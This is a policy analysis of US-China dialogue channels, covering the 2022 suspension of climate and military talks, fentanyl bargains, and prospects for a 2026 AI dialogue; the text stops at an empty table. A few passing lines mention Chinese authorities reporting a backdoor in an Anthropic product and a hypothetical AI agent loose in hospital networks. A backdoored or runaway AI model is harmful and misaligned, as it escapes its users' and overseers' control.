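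The formula's wording could let each government accuse the other of breaking it, Washington over a tariff and Beijing over an arms sale to Taiwan. "Fair and reciprocal" was Trump's phrase for the trade he wanted, and the White House put it in the title of its fact sheet on the summit. Respect is an old theme of Chinese diplomacy, and in dealings with Washington, Beijing usually raises it over Taiwan and China's political system.

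Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that He Yadong, the spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, described the New York session as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. If the dialogue were interrupted, the foreign ministry could thus cite the state of relations, and the Commerce Ministry could cite the state of the trade talks.

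Xi's remarks in Shenzhen on 19 November placed AI within the wider relationship. In Xinhua's account, he spoke about trade, then about cooperation on drugs, the return of illegal migrants and online fraud. He next called for the two countries to guard together against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Turning to Taiwan, he said the United States should "do the right thing" and avoid major disruptions to the relationship. He put no condition on AI. His only warning was about Taiwan, but it concerned damage to the whole relationship, which by Guo's account includes the AI dialogue. Trump said that the United States did not support Taiwan independence.

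Unlike Blinken, Xi did not separate cooperation from competition in his list. Nothing he said rules out letting a dispute over Taiwan end the AI talks, though this does not prove that he would.

### Xiao Qian's narrower request

Some Chinese experts ask for much less than Wang did. Xiao, the Tsinghua security scholar, argued on 3 September 2026, shortly before the New York session, that the main obstacles to cooperation against AI misuse were political. Experts had already discussed many of the technical questions in Track II meetings. Xiao wrote that official talks needed "a minimum level of mutual confidence", and that governments could help by not adding new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, not describing every development in AI as part of a rivalry, and protecting room for technical exchange.

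This version of the feasibility argument sets a condition that Washington could meet. Xiao's request concerned timing, and an American official could grant it by moving a date. Xiao did not ask Washington to repeal its export controls or change its policy on Taiwan. Xiao also applied the request to both governments, having described a cycle in which American restrictions on Chinese technology and Chinese action against American AI products each prompted more of the other. In one case, Chinese authorities reported a backdoor in a product of the American company Anthropic, and the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using it.

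Xiao also criticized Beijing for calling for serious technical talks without saying publicly what it wanted from them, which left the Americans setting much of the agenda. If Beijing had a worked-out list of technical aims, suspending the talks would mean a specific loss that outsiders could see. Without one, it can more easily treat the talks mainly as a sign of how relations are going.

Xiao's advice was tested in November, when the Commerce Department issued its chip rule just before the Shenzhen summit. The presidents met anyway, which is evidence against any strong claim that restrictions shortly before a meeting will wreck it. But a summit is harder to call off than a working-level meeting. If the dialogue held no separate round that month, the chip rule may have contributed, or the officials may have been busy with the summit.

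### How strictly Beijing applies the principle

Xiao's modest request and Wang's sweeping conditions may both represent Chinese thinking, so what Beijing has tolerated is a better guide than either. In the days before Sherman's visit in July 2021, China sanctioned seven American people and institutions, including the former Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross. According to Table.Media's *New sanctions complicate mission for US diplomat* (2021), it was retaliating for American measures against Chinese officials in Hong Kong. In *Sherman visit shows US' condescending attitude does not work on China* (2021), Xin Qiang, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, complained that Washington had created further obstacles before the visit by imposing the Hong Kong sanctions and landing military aircraft in Taiwan. Xiao raised much the same problem five years later. Sherman still went to Tianjin, and Chinese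 officials received her.

Beijing showed similar patience over Taiwan in the autumn of 2026. In early October, news reports said that Taiwan had received two F-16V fighter jets from the United States and expected another 64 within the year, under an order Washington had approved in 2019. Guo said that China firmly opposed such sales and asked the Americans to act prudently, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. arms sales to China's Taiwan region* (2026), but he did not announce any suspension. Beijing reacted more sharply to the chip rule in November. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for consultations, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. Guo called the rule "typical economic coercion" that went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip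 export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Neither ministry threatened the AI dialogue in these protests. But both accused Washington of departing from the leaders' understandings, on which the AI dialogue also rests, so Beijing could make the same argument about the dialogue later.

China has also expected the talks to continue despite its own restrictions. In October 2026, while the two governments were making progress on the incident channel, it proposed restricting exports of technology, including AI, on national security grounds, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). Beijing could fairly reply that Washington started the contest over export controls, but if technology restrictions damage the political climate, China's would too.

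Chinese and American observers disagree about how to interpret Beijing's conditions. Diao Daming of Renmin University in Beijing argued in 2021 that the two lists pointed Washington in the right direction, and that more cooperation would give the relationship a real "guardrail". On this view, the conditions are sincere and meeting them would improve relations. Mazzocco and The Diplomat also took the principle seriously, as a fact about Beijing that American negotiators would have to deal with. Kerry's American critics saw the principle as a bargaining position.

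The record fits a mixture of these views better than any one of them. Chinese officials have stated the principle in much the same terms for more than five years, about both climate and AI, which suggests that they believe it and are not improvising. But they apply it selectively. They have kept talking through sanctions, tariffs, chip controls and arms deliveries. Among these cases, they shut down the climate talks only over a prominent American politician's visit to Taiwan. One case is weak evidence for a rule, but it suggests that a highly public act over Taiwan is more dangerous to the AI talks than another export control would be.

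Beijing's conditions are too broad for Washington to protect the talks by meeting them. Beijing also seems unlikely to promise to keep the AI talks separate from other disputes, because that would contradict what Wang and Zhao repeatedly told the Americans. Keeping them separate in practice, without saying so, is more plausible, and Beijing has already allowed a good deal of this.

Xiao's article also points to a gap in the feasibility argument. Xiao fears that an AI malfunction could be mistaken for an attack. That mistake is most likely when relations are bad, so a warning line is more valuable at the times when Wang would expect cooperation to wither. Xiao proposed starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies of each government. Passing on a warning takes far less political goodwill than agreeing on how to test each other's models, and cutting off these contacts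 would be a much weaker form of protest than canceling talks.

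## How China suspended climate and military talks in August 2022

In April 2022, weeks after Ambassador Qin Gang spoke hopefully of climate cooperation, a Japanese broadcaster reported that Nancy Pelosi was about to visit Taiwan. On 7 April Wang Yi warned that China would respond firmly. The same day Pelosi tested positive for COVID-19 and postponed the trip, which gave both governments almost four months to prepare.

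*The 2022 Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (Scobell, Shao and colleagues, 2025) examines how the two sides read each other in those months. For this joint project, the United States Institute of Peace and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies each interviewed about a dozen policymakers and analysts in their own country. Some Chinese interviewees believed that Biden and Xi would not have spoken by phone on 28 July unless they had agreed that Pelosi would stay away. Some Americans thought Biden had made clear in that call that he would not stop her. The Americans also doubted that Beijing understood how little power a president has over the Speaker. Chinese interviewees disagreed about this, and several thought Biden had more influence than he admitted.

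Pelosi landed in Taipei on 2 August and left the next day. Newt Gingrich had also visited as Speaker in 1997, but he stopped in Beijing first (Kafura 2022, *Takeaways from Pelosi's Trip to Taiwan*). On 4 August Chinese forces began large exercises around the island. Five of their missiles landed in Japan's exclusive economic zone, and the White House summoned Qin that night to protest (Knickmeyer, Rising and Miller 2022, *China cuts off vital U.S. contacts over Pelosi Taiwan visit*).

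On 5 August, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), a short explanation followed by eight numbered measures. The first three cancel meetings between the two militaries. The other five suspend cooperation on returning illegal migrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, illegal drugs and climate change. The ministry did not say what would lead it to resume the meetings or the cooperation.

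### What each measure closed

The first line cancelled talks between theatre commanders, which would have let the head of US Indo-Pacific Command speak directly to the Chinese generals whose forces operate around Taiwan and in the South China Sea. It is not clear that Beijing gave anything up by cancelling them. Admiral John Aquilino, who took over the command in 2021, said in 2023 that he had a standing request to talk to two of those generals and that neither had accepted.

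Officials from the two defence departments had held defence policy coordination talks every year since 2005, focusing in recent years on crisis management. Beijing had never cancelled these talks before, according to the South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi’s Taiwan trip*. The third cancelled item was the meetings held under the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, where officers reviewed dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. China had skipped one of these meetings in 2020, complaining that the Americans were forcing it to meet without an agreed agenda.

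Among the civilian items, repatriation meant taking back Chinese citizens whom the United States wanted to deport, and American officials had complained for years that China was slow to do it. Legal assistance covers matters such as requests for evidence in criminal cases. The Diplomat's *China Suspends Military Dialogues, Climate Change Talks With US* (2022) raised the concern that this suspension would also hurt Americans whom China had detained or barred from leaving, because working-level officials had recently got three of them home. Cooperation against transnational crime is a looser category that includes smuggling, money laundering and fraud. On drugs, Washington mainly wanted China to stop the flow of chemicals used to make illegal fentanyl.

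Of the suspended talks, those on climate had the most planned. Kerry and Xie Zhenhua were about to set up a working group the two countries had promised in Glasgow, and officials had planned September meetings on methane, forests, clean energy and action by cities. All of this stopped, according to China Dialogue's *The implications of the US and China suspending climate cooperation*. Thom Woodroofe of the Asia Society told China Dialogue that Biden and Xi had endorsed the envoys' work only a week earlier. An analyst quoted by S&P Global could not tell whether the suspension applied only to the two envoys or also to research institutes.

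A Chinese Defence Ministry spokesman called the measures "fully reasonable, appropriate and moderate", Jiang (2022) reported in *China's Defense Ministry defends cancellation of military talks*. But Zhou Bo, a retired officer at Tsinghua University, told China Daily (2022) that the military measures were "unprecedentedly strong".

### The American replies and what stayed open

White House spokesman John Kirby called the decision irresponsible and said that at a tense time "you want to be able to talk", according to Defense One's *In ‘Irresponsible Act,’ China Trims Defense Communications with US* (2022). In Manila on 6 August, Blinken said that governments should not hold global issues "hostage" to their differences and that closing the climate talks "punishes the world", as Voice of America's *Blinken* (2022) reported. Kerry repeated almost word for word the line about existential transnational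 issues from Blinken's May speech, according to *U.S.-China diplomatic breakdown clouds outlook for global climate progress*. Washington was defending a principle it had stated publicly ten weeks earlier, and Beijing knew of it when it drew up the list.

On 10 August a reporter asked Wang Wenbin, a foreign ministry spokesman, about the American complaint that China was punishing the world by suspending climate talks. Wang said that the visit had damaged the political foundation of the relationship, that the United States would bear all the consequences, and that China would continue to pursue its own emission targets and multilateral climate work. He added that American measures against Chinese solar companies over Xinjiang had dealt a "direct blow" to the atmosphere for cooperation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press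 Conference on August 10, 2022* (2022). China had stopped the climate talks over Taiwan five days earlier, and it was now also citing the solar measures as a reason to doubt American seriousness.

On a 12 August press call, Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy at the White House, asked Beijing to reopen the closed channels, "not for our sake" but because the world expected it (White House, *On-the-Record Press Call by Kurt Campbell*, 2022). He also confirmed that Biden and Xi were still working out a possible face-to-face meeting, which they held in Bali that November. Beijing had therefore closed eight lower-level channels but kept the one between the two leaders open and was planning to use it.

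China also left economic and trade talks alone. Knickmeyer and her colleagues connected this to China's hope that Biden would lift Trump's tariffs. Several military channels stayed open as well. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, said the remaining channels were the senior ones, such as those between the presidents and between their top foreign-policy advisers. He told Xue (2022), in *US, China Trade Accusations Over Beijing’s Military Action Around Taiwan*, that the cancelled talks were lower-level, more scripted and better at building understanding over time. In December 2022 the Chinese Defence Ministry said that working-level contact between the militaries had never stopped, according to China Daily.

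The Pentagon called its Chinese counterparts several times during the week of the exercises, but they did not answer, the South China Morning Post reported, although the newspaper still listed the direct lines between defence ministers and between chiefs of staff as open.

### Lloyd Austin's call during the balloon incident

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down the Chinese surveillance balloon that had led Blinken to postpone his trip to Beijing. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's office immediately asked for a secure call with Wei Fenghe, the Chinese defence minister. Beijing again refused, although none of the eight measures covered that line.

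The Pentagon said that China "declined" the call, as Air and Space Forces Magazine reported, and the Chinese Defence Ministry confirmed that it had refused on purpose. Many accounts, including The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, say instead that the call went unanswered, which could also mean that the duty officer lacked authority or that nobody could find the minister. The refusal was conditional linkage applied to a crisis line, since the ministry said that the Americans had failed to create "the required atmosphere" for a conversation by using force against a civilian airship, according to Jiang (2023) in *China rejects US' phone call proposal*.

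Chinese diplomats were still talking to Washington, and on 7 February the embassy complained in person to senior officials at the State Department and the White House. Beijing was insisting that the balloon was a civilian matter, and a call between defence ministers would have undercut that position. So China may have refused the call for a reason specific to the balloon incident. But it had already refused a call that Austin requested after a Chinese fighter flew within 20 feet of an American reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea.

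American specialists explain this behaviour in different ways, and their explanations matter for any future AI line. Michael Green, who worked on Asia policy in the White House under George W. Bush, recalled that Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang Zemin after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in 2001. Green thinks the Chinese military does not want crisis lines because they make American patrols near China safer. Victor Cha of CSIS thinks the problem is that nobody in the Chinese system wants to take bad news to the top. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute said Chinese officials answer the phone when they think it will help them.

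If Green is right, an AI hotline might escape the military's suspicion as long as it deals with accidents and not patrols. Cha's explanation is more worrying for AI, because someone in a Chinese agency would have to tell their superiors that a Chinese system was out of control before anyone could warn the Americans. One case supports Cooper. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to say that the United States was not about to attack, and both calls went through. The Chinese had good reason to want to hear that. They would presumably also want to hear that an American AI agent was loose in their hospital networks, but they might be much less willing to take a call accusing them of releasing one.

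### When each channel reopened

The table gives times in months from 5 August 2022, rounded to the nearest month. The two governments announced a meeting for some items, but for others outsiders can identify only the first visible sign of cooperation.

| Item | Reopened | Months closed | What came just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre commanders' talk | 10 September 2024, by video | 25 | National security adviser Jake Sullivan's visit to Beijing, late August 2024 |
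| Defence policy coordination talks | 8–9 January 2024, Washington | 17 | Biden–Xi summit at Woodside, 15 November 2023, and a call between the top military officers in December |
| Maritime agreement meetings | 3–4 April 2024, Hawaii | 20 | Woodside, and a Biden–Xi phone call on 2 April |
| Return of migrants | No announced date; first large deportation flight in late June 2024 | 23 | Meeting in Vienna between the US homeland security secretary and China's public security minister, 18 February 2024 |
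| Criminal legal assistance | No clear public date | Unknown | Unknown |
| Transnational crime | No clear public date; on the agenda in Vienna, February 2024 | 18, to the Vienna meeting | Woodside |
| Counternarcotics | Agreed 15 November 2023; working group met 30 January 2024 | 15 to the agreement, 18 to the meeting | Woodside |
| Climate | Leaders agreed to resume 14 November 2022; Kerry in Beijing 16–19 July 2023; working group revived 14 November 2023 | 3, 11 and 15 | Bali summit; visits by Blinken and Yellen; envoys' talks at Sunnylands, California |

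Climate talks resumed first, but slowly. Biden and Xi agreed in Bali to let their officials talk again, but the balloon incident then interrupted the thaw. When Kerry visited Beijing in July 2023, the two sides discussed methane, coal, climate finance and American trade restrictions on solar panels and batteries, according to the United States Institute of Peace. They issued no joint statement and did not confirm that the working group would go ahead. Xi did not meet Kerry, although he did meet Henry Kissinger, who had been out of government for decades. Tiezzi concluded in *Can China-US Climate Diplomacy Make Progress?* that Beijing was reluctant to give Washington a diplomatic success because both sides thought the Americans wanted climate progress more. The envoys did not make real progress until they met at Sunnylands in early November, days before the Woodside summit.

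Military contact took longer to resume, and Beijing's stated reasons for withholding it changed. According to China Daily, by August 2023 China's Defence Ministry was complaining about arms sales to Taiwan, American operations near China and sanctions on a leader of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. That leader was Li Shangfu, who had replaced Wei as defence minister in March. Washington had sanctioned him in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons and kept the sanctions in place. Beijing dismissed Li in October 2023 for its own reasons, which removed one obstacle to talks without either government conceding.

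Beijing reopened the talks even though Washington never apologised for Pelosi's visit and kept approving arms for Taiwan while they were suspended. At Woodside the two presidents agreed to restore all three military items together, and the defence policy talks then took place in the week of Taiwan's presidential election, when Beijing could easily have found an excuse to delay them. Beijing did get an American concession on drug cooperation, but for the other talks the leaders' decision to repair relations seems to have mattered much more than any particular act. The dates do not show that the summits caused the reopenings, since officials may have held back the news for the presidents to announce.

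### The suspensions of 2010 and 2024

A dispute over Taiwan had led China to suspend military talks before. On 29 January 2010 the Obama administration notified Congress of arms sales to Taiwan worth about $6.4 billion, and the next day Beijing suspended military exchanges. Defense Secretary Robert Gates's planned trip to China did not go ahead. He complained that military affairs were the only area in which China had "held hostage" progress on shared security problems, a phrase Blinken echoed 12 years later. The break lasted about a year, according to The Diplomat, and Gates visited in January 2011, just before President Hu Jintao's state visit to Washington. Beijing made exceptions during the break, such as allowing the aircraft carrier USS Nimitz to call at Hong Kong in February 2010.

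On 17 July 2024 China suspended talks on arms control and nuclear non-proliferation, again citing arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held one round, in Washington in November 2023, and the Americans had been pressing for a second. A State Department spokesman said that Beijing was following Russia's lead in refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes went on. The talks had not resumed when Biden left office.

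The 2024 suspension was much narrower than the earlier ones. Beijing continued the defence policy talks and maritime meetings, which it had restored only months before, and the theatre commanders held their first call that September. It did not announce any suspension of the AI talks either, although the two sides had held them in Geneva two months earlier and they dealt partly with the same danger. In November Xi reached the Lima understanding with Biden on nuclear weapons and AI while his government was refusing nuclear talks. Beijing can evidently separate issues when it wants to, even if they overlap.

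The size of a US arms sale to Taiwan does not reliably predict whether China will suspend talks. In June 2024, shortly before China suspended talks, Washington approved sales worth about $360 million. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved packages worth more than $11 billion, the largest ever. China responded with sanctions on American defence companies and exercises around Taiwan, but preparations for Trump's visit to Beijing continued. In September 2026 the White House was reviewing a still larger package, which might badly damage the AI talks or not harm them at all, depending on what Beijing wants from Washington at the time.

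### Why Beijing chose these eight

Chinese interviewees told Scobell and colleagues that the choice was a matter of principle. They said the countermeasures showed that China sees the relationship as one system and has never accepted Blinken's division of it into competition, cooperation and confrontation. China, they said, halts cooperation elsewhere when the United States threatens "the core of its core interests". This fits what Wang Yi had been telling Kerry. But Beijing left trade alone, which is odd if it thought the relationship was indivisible.

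The simplest explanation for that, offered by The Diplomat, is that Beijing cut off what the Biden administration most wanted and kept what China most wanted. The pattern holds for climate, drugs, deportations and the military talks that Biden's officials called guardrails. Tiezzi later concluded that Beijing valued climate cooperation more as leverage than for its own sake.

Another explanation is that China lost little by suspending many of the items because they were already delivering little. The theatre commanders were not talking, the maritime meetings had lapsed once already, and China was taking back few deportees. Belinda Schäpe of the climate think tank E3G told China Dialogue that the two countries had made little progress in their bilateral climate work since Glasgow. A ministry that needed an impressive list quickly might sensibly choose items that looked important but hardly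 functioned. Both explanations predict nearly the same list, so the list cannot show which is right. The military talks are the hardest item for either explanation to account for. The Diplomat thought that losing them hurt Beijing as much as Washington, because neither wants an accidental war, while Green's view of the Chinese military implies that its leaders would hardly miss them.

Chinese interviewees credited the military exercises with keeping Pelosi's successor, Kevin McCarthy, from going to Taiwan. He met President Tsai Ing-wen in California in April 2023 instead. The interviewees defended closing the talks as a way to demonstrate principle. If Chinese officials generally share that view, they may conclude that closing talks adds little to a show of force. They may also conclude that it does them little harm, which could make them more willing to do it again.

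### How much harm the closure did

The clearest damage to climate cooperation was to its schedule. The working group due in September 2022 started more than a year late, and planned meetings on methane and other topics did not happen. Li Shuo of Greenpeace considered the loss serious because earlier talks had helped bring about the Paris Agreement and had played some part in China's promise to stop building coal plants abroad. Campbell predicted that the suspension would slow progress towards that year's United Nations climate conference, COP27. Governments at the conference still agreed to set up a fund for countries that suffer climate damage. They might have done more if Chinese and American envoys had prepared for it together, as they did before Paris, but nobody can show this.

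Informal contact also limited the harm, according to Dimitri de Boer of the environmental law group ClientEarth. He told China Daily's *New faces set to steer Sino-US climate ties* that the old friendship between Xie and Kerry had let an informal climate dialogue continue through the tension and had helped to bring the formal one back. Liu Yuanling of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences cited Xie's own tally of 31 video meetings and four meetings in person in one year. De Boer was speaking as both men retired, in an article full of tributes, so he may have been generous. Still, the quick recovery supports his account, because officials who had lost touch would have struggled to produce the Sunnylands statement, which backed a tripling of the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030, within four months of Kerry's visit. But the two men could not hold the September meetings or start a working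 group without permission.

Suspending the military talks risked an accident that nobody could contain, but none happened between August 2022 and early 2024. Pentagon officials counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade, but the rise began in 2021, before China suspended the talks. They reported fewer after the Woodside summit, and the decline began before the maritime meetings resumed. Orders from the top probably changed how Chinese pilots flew. Going without some of their safety talks for up to two years may therefore have done the two countries little measurable harm, partly through luck.

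On 4 August 2022 Washington postponed an intercontinental missile test to avoid inflaming the crisis. Chinese interviewees did not recognise this as a conciliatory signal until Americans explained it at a Track II meeting. With so many official channels closed or silent, the explanation came too late to ease tensions.

### What the AI talks have in common with the suspended ones

Shortly before the September 2026 summit, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who has since worked on AI safety, listed the 2022 closures among the ways talks with China fail. Kimmel also described the refused call of 2023 as a possible "prologue" to an AI hotline that nobody uses in a politically sensitive incident.

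The AI dialogue resembles the talks Beijing has suspended in several ways. It is new, and Beijing has tended to close talks before they have produced much, such as a climate working group that had not yet met and arms control talks that had held one round. By late 2026 the AI dialogue had held one confirmed formal session. The foreign ministry's list of summit results names it as a separate item, so the ministry could suspend it with a one-line announcement. The trigger could be something American negotiators do not control, such as a trip by a member of Congress, and they could not guarantee Beijing that it would not happen.

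The AI talks also lack the long-standing relationship between negotiators that limited the damage to climate cooperation. Kerry and Xie had known each other for years before their governments stopped talking. Bessent and He Lifeng know each other from tariff negotiations, and if relations broke down they would have many issues besides AI to discuss. Most of the people with long experience of discussing AI accidents with each other are experts who meet in Track II. They could explain a misunderstood gesture, as their counterparts did with the missile test, but they cannot order a ministry to act on a warning.

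However, China's Commerce Ministry treats the AI dialogue as part of the economic and trade consultations, which China did not suspend in 2022. As long as Beijing wants tariff cuts, it has a reason to keep meeting the officials who can grant them. This protection would weaken if the tariff talks failed, and even while they lasted Beijing could drop AI from the agenda without cancelling a meeting. Washington's interest in AI talks is also less obvious than its interest in climate talks was. Bessent has pushed for the AI talks, but Trump has spoken of guardrails with little enthusiasm, so suspending the talks would hurt his administration less than losing the climate talks hurt Biden's.

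People who have dealt with Beijing officially do not expect AI talks to be very resilient. Kimmel asked seven former US officials with experience of such dialogues, and six people involved in Track II work, to rate 12 possible topics for AI talks. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance of productive discussion: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the gap between the groups could reflect the former officials' experience of cancelled meetings.

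## How fentanyl cooperation was traded for other concessions

Drug cooperation is the only one of the eight items China suspended in August 2022 that Washington openly made a concession to restore. Beijing resumed it when the United States removed a Chinese police laboratory from a trade blacklist. Beijing had suspended it over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which had nothing to do with the blacklisting, so the suspension looks more like leverage than a protest on principle.

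Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid roughly 50 times as strong as heroin. Traffickers, mostly in Mexico, make it from industrial chemicals called precursors, many of which they buy from China. Synthetic opioids, chiefly fentanyl, killed 72,776 people in the United States in 2023 and 47,735 in 2024, according to Zoe Liu's written testimony to Congress, *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis* (2026). China reports no fentanyl problem of its own. "There's an asymmetry here, which is quite fundamental," Peter Reuter, who studies drug markets at the University of Maryland, told Domino Theory. When one government cares far more than the other about a problem, the other can easily demand concessions in return for its help.

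### The ban of 2019

Trump and Xi struck the earliest of these bargains in Buenos Aires on 1 December 2018. Trump put off a tariff increase planned for January, and Xi agreed to control fentanyl drugs as a class. Before the change, a Chinese chemist could alter the molecule slightly and sell the new version legally until regulators listed it. The new Chinese rule took effect on 1 May 2019. It defined the class by chemical structure, so it covered variants that nobody had yet made.

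Nine days later, on 10 May, Trump raised the tariff from 10 to 25 percent after trade talks broke down, ending the US side of the exchange. China still kept its ban through the rest of the trade war and the 2022 suspension of counternarcotics cooperation.

The ban did what Xi had promised. Seizures of fentanyl shipped directly from China fell from more than 116 kilograms in 2017 to under 200 grams in 2019, according to the review *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care*. But Mexican cartels took over manufacturing, using precursors bought from Chinese suppliers, and some production moved to India, according to Wang and Lassi (2022) in *Combating illicit fentanyl*. Both governments felt cheated, because China had kept its word and Americans were still dying.

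### The police institute on the blacklist

In spring 2020 the US Commerce Department added nine Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which bars companies from supplying listed foreign organisations with American goods without a licence. It listed them for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. One was the Institute of Forensic Science, part of China's Ministry of Public Security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020) included an address for the institute in a Xinjiang city. Officials would consider licences for a few kinds of goods case by case and would normally refuse the rest.

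The institute also worked on drugs. According to Global Times (2023), China's foreign ministry complained that Washington was sanctioning China's narcotics authorities while asking for their help, and that this had "seriously hindered" fentanyl monitoring. Ambassador Qin Gang called the listing "shocking" in 2022, according to Reuters' *Biden removes sanctions from Chinese institute in push for fentanyl help* (2023).

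Beijing's objection was reasonable, because a police laboratory that cannot buy American instruments may be worse at identifying drugs. But some cooperation continued for two years after the listing, so the listing cannot have made cooperation impossible. Beijing made removing the laboratory from the list a condition for resuming work that it had stopped for another reason.

The day before Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023, a source told Reuters that Washington was ready to lift the restrictions (Cyprus Mail, 2023). The presidents announced on 15 November that drug cooperation would resume, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Removal* (2023) took effect the next day. A State Department spokesman called the listing "a barrier" to cooperation, according to South China Morning Post's *Beijing warns companies against selling equipment, precursors for fentanyl*.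 According to Yang's *Two Chinese institutes removed from US 'Entity List'* (2023), China's narcotics commission said that Washington had delisted two bodies, the institute and the National Narcotics Laboratory, but the American notices name only the institute.

In return, Beijing quickly resumed cooperation. China's narcotics commission had warned Chinese companies about precursor sales before the summit, according to Brookings, a Washington research institute. The joint working group met in January 2024, and China put seven more substances under control that September and another two in July 2025.

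Some of these controls were overdue. A United Nations commission had voted in March 2022 to restrict three of the seven substances and in March 2024 to restrict the two that China controlled in 2025. Treaty members, including China, have to follow such votes. The bargain may have led China to act sooner, but the United States was making concessions partly in return for controls that China was already obliged to adopt.

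China also acted against at least one company, the chemical supplier Hubei Aoks. When American prosecutors announced charges against it in November 2024, they said Chinese police had told them about arrests and the company's dissolution. Liu thinks the case shows that Beijing can act against particular firms when it wants to, but she warns against treating it as proof of systematic enforcement.

Republicans in Congress attacked the exchange at once. Cory Mills, a congressman from Florida, called it a "dangerous precedent" and asked whether Washington would also delist Huawei if China offered help on climate, according to South China Morning Post's *China 'not willing' to cooperate on fentanyl crisis until institute was removed*. Four senators, including J.D. Vance, now the vice president, demanded that the department put the institute back on the list, according to the Office of Senator Bill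 Hagerty's *Hagerty, Blackburn, Britt, Vance Urge Biden Admin to Return China Lab* (2023).

The Biden administration had good reason to make the deal, because overdoses were killing more than 100,000 Americans a year. But dropping a human rights penalty to get help with drugs conflicted with Blinken's promise never to give up American principles for cooperation. The administration kept Kerry's similar promise on climate, but Beijing now knew that it would make an exception when enough Americans were dying.

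### Tariffs as a bargaining tool

On 1 February 2025 Trump ordered a new 10 percent tariff on Chinese goods, citing fentanyl, and in early March he doubled it. He used a 1977 law that gives presidents economic powers in an emergency. He later lifted part of the tariff in exchange for concessions from China.

China published a white paper on its drug controls the same week, blaming American demand for the crisis. According to the paper, five Chinese companies made medical fentanyl, they had exported less than 10 kilograms in 2023, none of it to North America, and the authorities had removed more than 140,000 illegal advertisements. Nobody outside China has verified these figures. Beijing also put retaliatory tariffs on American farm goods, and a foreign ministry spokesman said in May that the fentanyl tariffs "significantly undermine" cooperation against drugs.

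Even so, Beijing kept the working group going despite a tariff that Washington justified by blaming China for American overdose deaths. In 2022, by contrast, it had suspended cooperation.

When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, Trump halved the fentanyl tariff to 10 percent, and China agreed to restrict precursors bound for North America and to drop its retaliatory duties. In November Beijing began requiring export licences for 13 chemicals sold to the United States, Mexico and Canada. Exports to other countries don't need these licences, so a trafficker could presumably ship through one of them.

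Americans disagree about the value of this deal. Prescott (2026), in *Foreign Policy Outcomes Can Be Hard to Measure. This One Isn't*, saw it as little more than a pledge to continue what Biden's pressure had already achieved. Prescott had worked on the earlier deal in Biden's National Security Council, so he was hardly neutral. Liu gives Trump more credit. She says the tariffs made fentanyl a top bargaining issue and may have sped up China's new controls, but she warns that tariffs encourage Beijing to offer visible rules without sustained enforcement.

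### After the Supreme Court ruling

Less than four months after the bargain, in February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the largest of Trump's tariffs because the emergency law did not authorise them (Wiseman 2026, *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down*). The fentanyl tariff rested on that law. China had already negotiated away half of the duty, and the ruling removed the other half without any concession in return.

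In 2025 Trump ended the duty exemption for low-value parcels from China, arguing that smugglers used them to ship drugs. The US Court of International Trade later upheld the measure, ruling that the emergency law did allow him to revoke such exemptions, according to Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break*.

The administration then looked for other laws to support its tariffs. It proposed duties on sixty economies under Section 301, a provision against unfair trade practices (Atlantic Council, *Can Section 301 effectively replace IEEPA?*, 2026). By late July it was using several of these laws (Kurtzleben, *Trump administration employs new legal paths for tariffs after Supreme Court defeat*, 2026). A Section 301 duty must respond to a trade complaint. Trump can still lower tariffs to reward China for action on drugs, but Beijing no longer has a specific drug tariff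 to negotiate away.

Beijing increased its cooperation after February, which suggests it had not been cooperating only to be rid of the fentanyl tariff. In May, about a week after Trump's visit to Beijing, it added three more chemicals to the licensing list. That month American officials passed on information about two Chinese suspects, and in August Chinese police arrested 21 people in a case they worked on with the FBI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). The chemicals in that case were not yet on any control list.

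*禁毒合作写入成果共识，中美还可以做更多事* (2026), a commentary from Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News, reported that the FBI and the Ministry of Public Security had set up a drug working group in January 2026. They now also have working groups on online fraud, violent crimes against children and the pursuit of fugitives, so police cooperation has spread well beyond the drug problem that Washington originally made concessions to address.

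Drug cooperation in 2026 does not prove that it can continue independently of other issues, because Beijing still had plenty to gain from Washington, including further tariff cuts and friendly summits. The timing of Beijing's announcements also suggests that it saved some for the summits. It adjusted its export controls on precursors again on 22 September, the day before Xi's state visit to Washington began. In Shenzhen in November, after the tariff had ended, Xi said drug cooperation could go deeper on the same basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" that Beijing wants for the whole relationship, according to Xinhua.

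### Checking and reversing each concession

The concessions varied widely in how easily outsiders could verify them and how quickly the government that made them could reverse them.

| Concession | How outsiders could check it | How fast its giver could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
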